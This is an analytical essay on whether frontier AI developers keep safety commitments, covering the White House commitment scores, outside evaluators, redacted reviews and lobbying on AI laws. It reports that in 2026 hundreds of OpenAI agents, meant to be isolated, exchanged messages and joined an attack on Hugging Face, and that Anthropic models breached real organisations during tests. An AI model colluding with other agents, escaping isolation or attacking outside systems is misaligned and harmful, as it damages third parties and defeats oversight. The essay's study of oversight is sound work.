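In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether the companies kept these commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. One indicator is whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it.

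Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. The two scorers agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The final column of this table is a rough estimate of what each commitment costs and is not part of the scoring.

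| Commitment | Average score | Likely cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made images and sound | 92% | Small, and nothing for a company without such models |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% | Small for capabilities, larger for bad test results |
| Research the risks to society | 55% | Staff and computing time |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% | Secrecy |
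| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | Staff, and delay if the tests find something |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Moderate, and some of the work can be sold |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Small |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Heavy spending and less convenient research |

One of the paper's tables gives Palantir full marks for protecting weights, which would raise that average to 23 per cent, but elsewhere Wang and colleagues count Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero.

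Companies scored highest on a very cheap commitment and lowest on what is probably the most expensive one, but their scores on the others don't follow cost. A bounty for people who report faults is cheap and useful to the company, yet half the companies scored nothing for it. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, though Google could easily have afforded to do this.

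The pattern is clearer within a single commitment, where fewer companies earned the point for indicators that required them to reveal more. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. All sixteen had joined a forum for sharing safety information, and nine shared non-public information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

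The method would produce much the same pattern if companies kept their promises in secret. A company that kept all thirty promises but published evidence for only fifteen would score 50 per cent, the same as a company that kept only fifteen and published evidence for each. This matters most for weight security, where companies have a good reason to say little. The 17 per cent therefore shows only that most companies gave the public no way to tell whether they had protected their models. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security, but they point out that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably say more than they do.

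The scoring also counts promises that are easy to keep as much as difficult ones. Telling customers what a model is good at earns one point, and so does a programme to catch insiders who might steal the model's weights. A company could miss every point for securing the weights and still score 90 per cent overall.

The average across all sixteen companies is not very useful to someone planning for frontier developers, because it includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry safety association called the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74 per cent. The same six averaged only 44 per cent on weight security. Meta, which was then giving away the weights of its main models, scored zero, but the other five still averaged just 53 per cent.

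Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company had accepted a costly constraint. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case those companies had less to change. The paper recommends that companies publish a report, for example after six months, on what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed anything.

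### What companies disclosed about their accidents

Companies faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, when their own models attacked other people's computers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Because the attack was already public, OpenAI would have struggled to keep its part secret for long, but it could have published far less than it did.

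OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and METR's findings were unflattering. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The investigators had to press OpenAI for some of the information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit became three visits totaling six days. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. It then redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

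The outside investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious accidents had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. A developer that is free to refuse the next investigation can therefore influence the current one without asking for any changes.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 had also run on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The announcement exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and bad publicity. But it came two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, which gave companies an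 obvious reason to search their own records, so we can't tell whether Anthropic would have found or published as much if Hugging Face hadn't gone first.

Other disclosures were slower or less voluntary. The Australian government was notified months after an OpenAI agent reached one of its portals, and Google disclosed an incident from May after a newspaper asked about it.

A company may report an incident late because it kept quiet or because it didn't know about the incident. OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had their transcripts. A plan that depends on developers warning one another fails in either case. A legal duty to report can only help with incidents that a company has noticed, so companies also need better monitoring to detect the rest.

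### The terms for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are supposed to deal with both problems, because they can look for incidents themselves without waiting for the company to report them. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" and said they should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

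The companies offered less in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. One of the people said the talks also covered having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

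Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it would keep the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether OpenAI had made major redactions.

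Both replies leave the companies in control of confidential material, including much of what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord also calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

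Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

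METR doesn't need permission to publish. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models are off limits.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

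#### Is it an employee's access?

Mowshowitz credits both companies with letting evaluators in but argues that neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised. He thinks even a well-meaning company finds this promise expensive and annoying to keep because it must protect its intellectual property. Anthropic's terms support him to some extent, since they compare evaluators' access with that of its risk-assessment teams rather than that of the engineers who build the models and must know their design.

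How much evaluators need to know about a model's design depends on what they are checking. They could probably confirm a pause in pretraining without knowing the design, but they might well need it to judge whether a new training method makes a model harder to monitor.

The exclusion of legally privileged documents could matter more after an accident. Companies often have lawyers direct the investigation of a serious incident, so the frankest account of what went wrong may be privileged. An evaluator would then have to work out what happened from other records.

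METR's six evaluators are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about the number of evaluators is hard to dispute. He suggests watching whether that number grows as the models become more capable.

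The evaluators' independence is another concern, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, though developers give it free use of their models.

METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise the companies that give it access. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and its framing. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other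 evaluator. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate a critical review, although the criticism concerned the quality of an argument and did not reveal anything a rival could use.

#### How much the pledge changed

The pledge was a smaller concession for Anthropic than it would have been for a company that had never admitted outside evaluators. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, shows that a METR staff member had already spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

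In October, Anthropic added a larger team, a continuing presence and a general right to publish. In doing so it gave up real secrecy, because evaluators who visit for three weeks see what the company has prepared, while those who stay may also see how it works when it isn't preparing for a visit. OpenAI's matching pledge is harder to assess. METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring, which is much less than the continuing access Amodei described.

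### METR's report on Anthropic's pace

On 5 November, METR published the investigation behind its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The work began before the September pledge and was separate from it, according to a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The investigation is nonetheless the best example so far of what an outsider can learn from inside a frontier developer, and of what the company will then keep from the public.

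METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025.

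METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in the research itself. People still directed the work and mostly used AI as an assistant. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

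The doubling may be an overestimate. Benchmarks measure tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the following twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion either, and its view had changed during the investigation.

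#### What outsiders could not have seen

The acceleration is much harder to see in Anthropic's released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace was steady apart from one jump at Mythos. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR had data on three such models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

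Even specialists had underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Any plan in which developers slow down before reaching a dangerous capability requires this information early, and benchmark scores for released models may come months too late.

Anthropic's voluntary publications had not filled the gap. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praised the company's August risk report for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, provided it had not left out the worst. METR, which also saw a private version of the report, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by ETV Bharat. These judgements can both be right, because a company can volunteer a great deal and still understate the most important fact. Only someone with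 access to the private data could have noticed the understatement.

According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR said after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish, who is responsible for that policy at Anthropic, promised an analysis of where the company stood against it.

#### What Anthropic removed

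METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that an explanation of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

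His second reason is serious. If rivals copied whatever had doubled Anthropic's speed, everyone would have less time for safety work. It is also very convenient, because it lets a company describe any valuable trade secret as a danger to the public. And it doesn't obviously justify everything Anthropic removed. METR said the redactions limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, but a rival would learn much less from a more exact figure for speed than from an account of its causes.

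How much a developer removed in 2026 seems to have depended on how much the information would help a rival.

| Outside review in 2026 | Main subject | What the public version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four developers, February to March | Risks from agents used inside the companies | Nothing more that was important to the conclusions, except where METR says so |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, published in August | The attack on Hugging Face | Non-public information; the investigators stood by their findings |
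| METR at Anthropic, August to October | How fast models are improving, and why | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Three reviews are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the pattern in the White House scores, where fewer companies earned the points that required them to reveal more. They also suggest that developers protect some things more than their reputation. OpenAI let outsiders describe hundreds of its agents conspiring in an attack, and Anthropic let METR say that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

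The second of these disclosures may not have hurt Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares, and investors could easily take a doubling of its pace as good news. A finding that progress had stalled or that a safeguard customers relied on had failed would be a better test of whether Anthropic will let its evaluators publish something that costs it money.

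## Accepting regulation: what developers say and what they lobby for

A developer can lose less from a law than from a promise it makes alone, because the law binds its rivals too. In both of the two-company games described earlier, each company gets 4 if a law makes both hold back and 2 if they race. A company can therefore refuse to slow down alone and still campaign sincerely for a law that slows everyone down.

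Some laws cost a large developer almost nothing, and may widen its lead over smaller rivals if compliance costs about the same for everyone. For example, a compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and 10 per cent for one that earns $200 million.

A developer's support for regulation is more informative when it is specific. Calling for regulation in general commits the company to very little, since there is no text for it to object to. Backing a particular bill shows which duties it would accept. Obeying an order it opposed shows that a government could impose a loss on it.

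### Calling for regulation

On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Such rules could either add to the duties that states impose or replace them with weaker ones.

Fortune (2026) reported that in April OpenAI backed Illinois' SB 3444, under which frontier developers would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would extend to cases where AI helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI could consistently want both mandatory safety rules and a limit on lawsuits, but only the rules would be a costly constraint.

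Amodei's call for regulation in June 2026 was more specific. He wrote that Anthropic had concentrated on transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so stricter rules might have missed them. He thought the risks were now clear, and he wanted the mandatory tests and the power to block releases described earlier. He also asked for protection against political favouritism, which soon became a practical concern for Anthropic.

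### Positions on particular laws

The table records public positions. A company that is missing from a row was not necessarily neutral.

| Law or proposal | Supported | Opposed or sought changes | Main effect on a leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Safety plans, the ability to shut a model down, lawsuits by the state |
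| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI, which wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Published safety framework, accident reports, fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic; OpenAI, once the governor had signed it | Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president | Similar to SB 53 |
| Illinois' SB 315, 2026 | Anthropic | – | Transparency duties |
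| Illinois' SB 3444, proposed in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Less liability |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, proposed in 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic | Freedom from state rules |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter | Meta refused to sign | Risk assessment, security, reports to regulators |

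Anthropic's support was most hesitant for SB 1047, the most demanding of the state bills. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, to remove the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. Wiener narrowed the bill, and in August Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the federal government should make rules of this kind. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

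A year later, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED (2025). Under the test for cost, this endorsement is weak evidence that developers will accept costly constraints. Anthropic (2025) said that the law "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The fine is at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in about eight minutes at its third-quarter 2026 rate. But the company asked for more than the bill required, including greater detail about tests and safeguards.

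Under SB 53, Anthropic gave up some freedom to change its mind. It said the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. The law requires developers to follow their own published frameworks but lets them revise those frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause.

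Anthropic's campaign against federal preemption, the overriding of state laws, is better evidence. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing senators to agree. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied against the ban, which irritated White House officials. Amodei argued in The New York Times that the ban was far too blunt and would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic had worked to preserve laws that would bind it, at some risk to its relations with an administration that was both a customer and a potential regulator.

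The EU Code is a poor test of developers' willingness to accept constraints because the EU's AI Act binds them whether or not they sign. Signing gives them an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta gave up that way of showing compliance but still has the same duties under the Act. The same is true of xAI for the chapters on transparency and copyright, which it did not sign.

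### Political spending

Companies and their executives also spend money on candidates who will vote on these laws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favour lighter regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation doesn't prove OpenAI's position. The donation is also consistent with his November 2026 call for common standards, if he wants one national standard and no state ones.

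Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections and then took back $25 million, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. That left Meta's spending at $40 million, twice Anthropic's donation.

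Anthropic also lobbies for its own commercial interests. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour data centres. We can therefore infer little from total spending about whether a company wants to be regulated, since the same lobbyists may ask for a safety law and for easier building permits.

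### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

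A company that signs the accord can leave when the terms become burdensome. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The signatories did accept a small constraint, because they made a public promise to a president who could embarrass them for breaking it and who has other ways to punish companies that displease him.

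### The bill that Anthropic wrote

On 16 October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been giving to members of Congress. Safety advocates attacked the draft, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. The draft is unusually good evidence of what Anthropic would accept, because the company chose the wording.

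Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, keep them secure and submit to outside evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explain how the government could block a model:

1. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer may pay the evaluator, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
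2. Commerce decides whether to ask a federal court to act, and must make its own detailed case.
3. The judge decides without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public.
4. The judge may halt the model only if the danger is foreseeable and imminent, and could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

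Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

Mowshowitz argues that even the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold, and that is probably right. The draft's test concerns future harm, so Commerce could have argued that agents able to break into one company might soon do far worse. But it would have had to convince a judge that such a disaster was imminent.

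#### A weaker bill than the one before Congress

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Hashim found Anthropic's version much weaker. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or official standards, and the Commerce Department could never set such standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits.

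The draft was stronger in some respects. It would let a court halt a model that a developer was using only internally, and would require developers to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had added both provisions after the summer's incidents. The power over internal use is a real concession, because a developer could otherwise keep using a model it was forbidden to sell. Bullock also preferred the draft's terms for evaluators' access to information, and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had.

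The most surprising part of the draft was preemption, which would have overridden the main provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. The draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law, which its critics denied. Cimino replied that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

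#### Why Anthropic might have wanted limits

The government had punished Anthropic earlier that year for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the defence secretary labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

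Bullock gives a more sympathetic version of the same explanation. The draft was weakest where FRONTIER gave officials the most discretion, in making new rules and in emergency shutdowns. Those are the powers a president who disliked one developer could most easily abuse, so someone who cared about safety but distrusted the executive branch might reasonably limit them.

Anthropic had good reason for this distrust, which matters for any plan that relies on deferring to a regulator. The safeguards that prevent an official from punishing a disfavoured company can also prevent the official from stopping a dangerous model in time. A court hearing after an emergency order would protect the company with less delay in stopping the model. Mowshowitz prefers that approach because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

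Anthropic may also have had enough influence to delay a rival bill. Punchbowl's unnamed sources, as relayed by Newsquawk, said Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing the bill until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic might have objected that the bill was too weak, too strict or badly drafted, so the delay wouldn't by itself be evidence that the company was avoiding regulation.

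### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei called for federal legislation that went well beyond the October draft. The table compares his five principles with what Anthropic had already done or announced, as InfoCom and Gupta describe them in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

| Principle | What Anthropic had done or announced | What the law would add |
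|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Had begun assessing its internal training and use of models | A legal duty covering training, internal use and release |
| Testing and auditing | Tested its models and invited outside testers | Tests by public agencies or licensed third parties, with power to block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Hosted METR | The same duty for rivals |
| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | Announced a trial in which it would wait 14 days before using a new model in capabilities research | A wait of 60 to 90 days |
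| Pacing the frontier | Delayed one pretraining run on its own judgement | Power to prevent training or deployment when safeguards lag behind capabilities |

The last two principles would restrict Anthropic the most. If a developer trained three models a year that advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait after each would keep its newest model out of capabilities research for 42 days a year. A 75-day wait would raise the total to 225 days. A qualified agency could also extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company would be unlikely to accept this alone, but a federal law would make all its American rivals wait too.

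Chinese developers would not follow the speed limit, so Amodei combined it with measures to hold them back. He asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to end remote access from China to data centres. These measures would mainly burden Chinese developers and the companies that supply them, and would protect Anthropic's lead while it waited.

Anthropic's largest proposed concession to a regulator is the power to prevent training. It would let an authority decide when the company could build its next model, which neither SB 53 nor the October draft did. Amodei also said that federal rules should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the new law, whereas the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have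 limited liability.

So far, though, the principles are what Amodei called "an early outline". Cimino said in October that the draft left out pacing because the idea was so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn it into law. That is plausible for an idea published in September. But Anthropic's most costly proposals were in an essay, while the text it had given legislators was much milder. A revised bill with a 60-day wait and a power over training would be much stronger evidence of what the company is willing to accept.

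Some members of Congress want stricter limits than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Even so, the article describes Amodei's proposal as more detailed and more explicit in its limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

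### Whether there is a regulator to defer to

Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as the work of "negative forces", and argues that strict rules could let China catch up. His administration has relied mostly on executive orders and voluntary pledges. As long as he opposes creating an authority to set the pace of development, a company gives up nothing by offering to obey one.

The offer could still help create the authority, since legislators may find it easier to pass a law that leading companies support. The new Congress convenes in January 2027, and Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts. If a bill that gives the authority real powers advances, each company will have to decide whether to lobby for it, stay silent or ask for exemptions.

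### The capture objection

Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected to Amodei's principles within hours as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. Like The American Conservative, he argued that the rules would favour established developers over newcomers. He also complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it.

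One reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Le Pogam's own start-up would probably be exempt. But a well-funded challenger could pass the research threshold before it had any revenue, and would then face the same duties as OpenAI.

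A waiting period could also protect established companies. If every developer must wait 75 days, a challenger can't catch up with the leader by using its newest model sooner. This advantage is hard to avoid in any plan that slows the whole frontier, because a challenger exempted from the wait would become the next company to race ahead.

Industry can also capture regulation by making it too weak, and the October draft is better evidence of that. Self-certified evaluators, a high threshold and a slow route to a court order would all have suited the companies being regulated. Cimino said Anthropic was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. Amodei later called for public or licensed testers, which would partly address this problem.

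A company's support for a bill does not by itself show either form of capture. A more useful test is whether people with no stake in the company want the same text. Many safety advocates supported SB 53 alongside Anthropic but preferred the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft.

### Anthropic's second safety framework

Even a strict law may achieve little if companies comply only on paper. Mowshowitz claims that Anthropic has already shown it will write one document for the law and a different one "for real". SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply, and also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy.

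Anthropic openly keeps its compliance framework separate from its scaling policy. It says that the framework is for meeting SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the scaling policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy" and may go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company will use separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy. Anthropic later said that it also uses the compliance framework to meet New York's and the EU's rules.

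The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also describes how Anthropic protects its model weights and responds to accidents, so it is not necessarily a sham. There is also a respectable reason to keep a voluntary policy outside the law, which is that the company's lawyers would remove ambitious commitments if each one could lead to a fine.

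But keeping the voluntary scaling policy separate from the compliance framework lets Anthropic choose which promises the state can enforce. SB 53 requires risk assessments under the developer's own framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is easier to drop. An auditor could test Mowshowitz's charge by comparing the two documents line by line. If the scaling policy included a duty to delay a dangerous model but the compliance framework did not, Anthropic would be taking credit for a promise without accepting legal responsibility for it.

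A single framework doesn't solve the problem either, because the developer still writes it and can benefit from ambiguous wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when such a model could also act autonomously for long periods.

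### Obeying a costly order

Anthropic has obeyed at least one costly order that it opposed. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told it to stop foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, as MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports. The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

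The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied, but said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and that the same standard would halt almost every new model in the industry. On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

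The suspension lasted about 18 days. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, it was about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. Anthropic lost only part of that, because it could still sell its other models, but some customers also lost confidence that its best models would stay available.

The episode is strong evidence that a government can restrain a frontier developer quickly. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would willingly accept restraint, because breaking export law can bring heavy fines and prison sentences. The order also left the company free to train new models. Anthropic doesn't accept every government decision, and it filed two lawsuits over its treatment in the dispute with the Pentagon.

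Representative Ted Lieu called it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to rely on an export law to act, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). His bill would make developers report incidents and prepare responses ranging from slowing a system to shutting it down. Anthropic made similar complaints about the June order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

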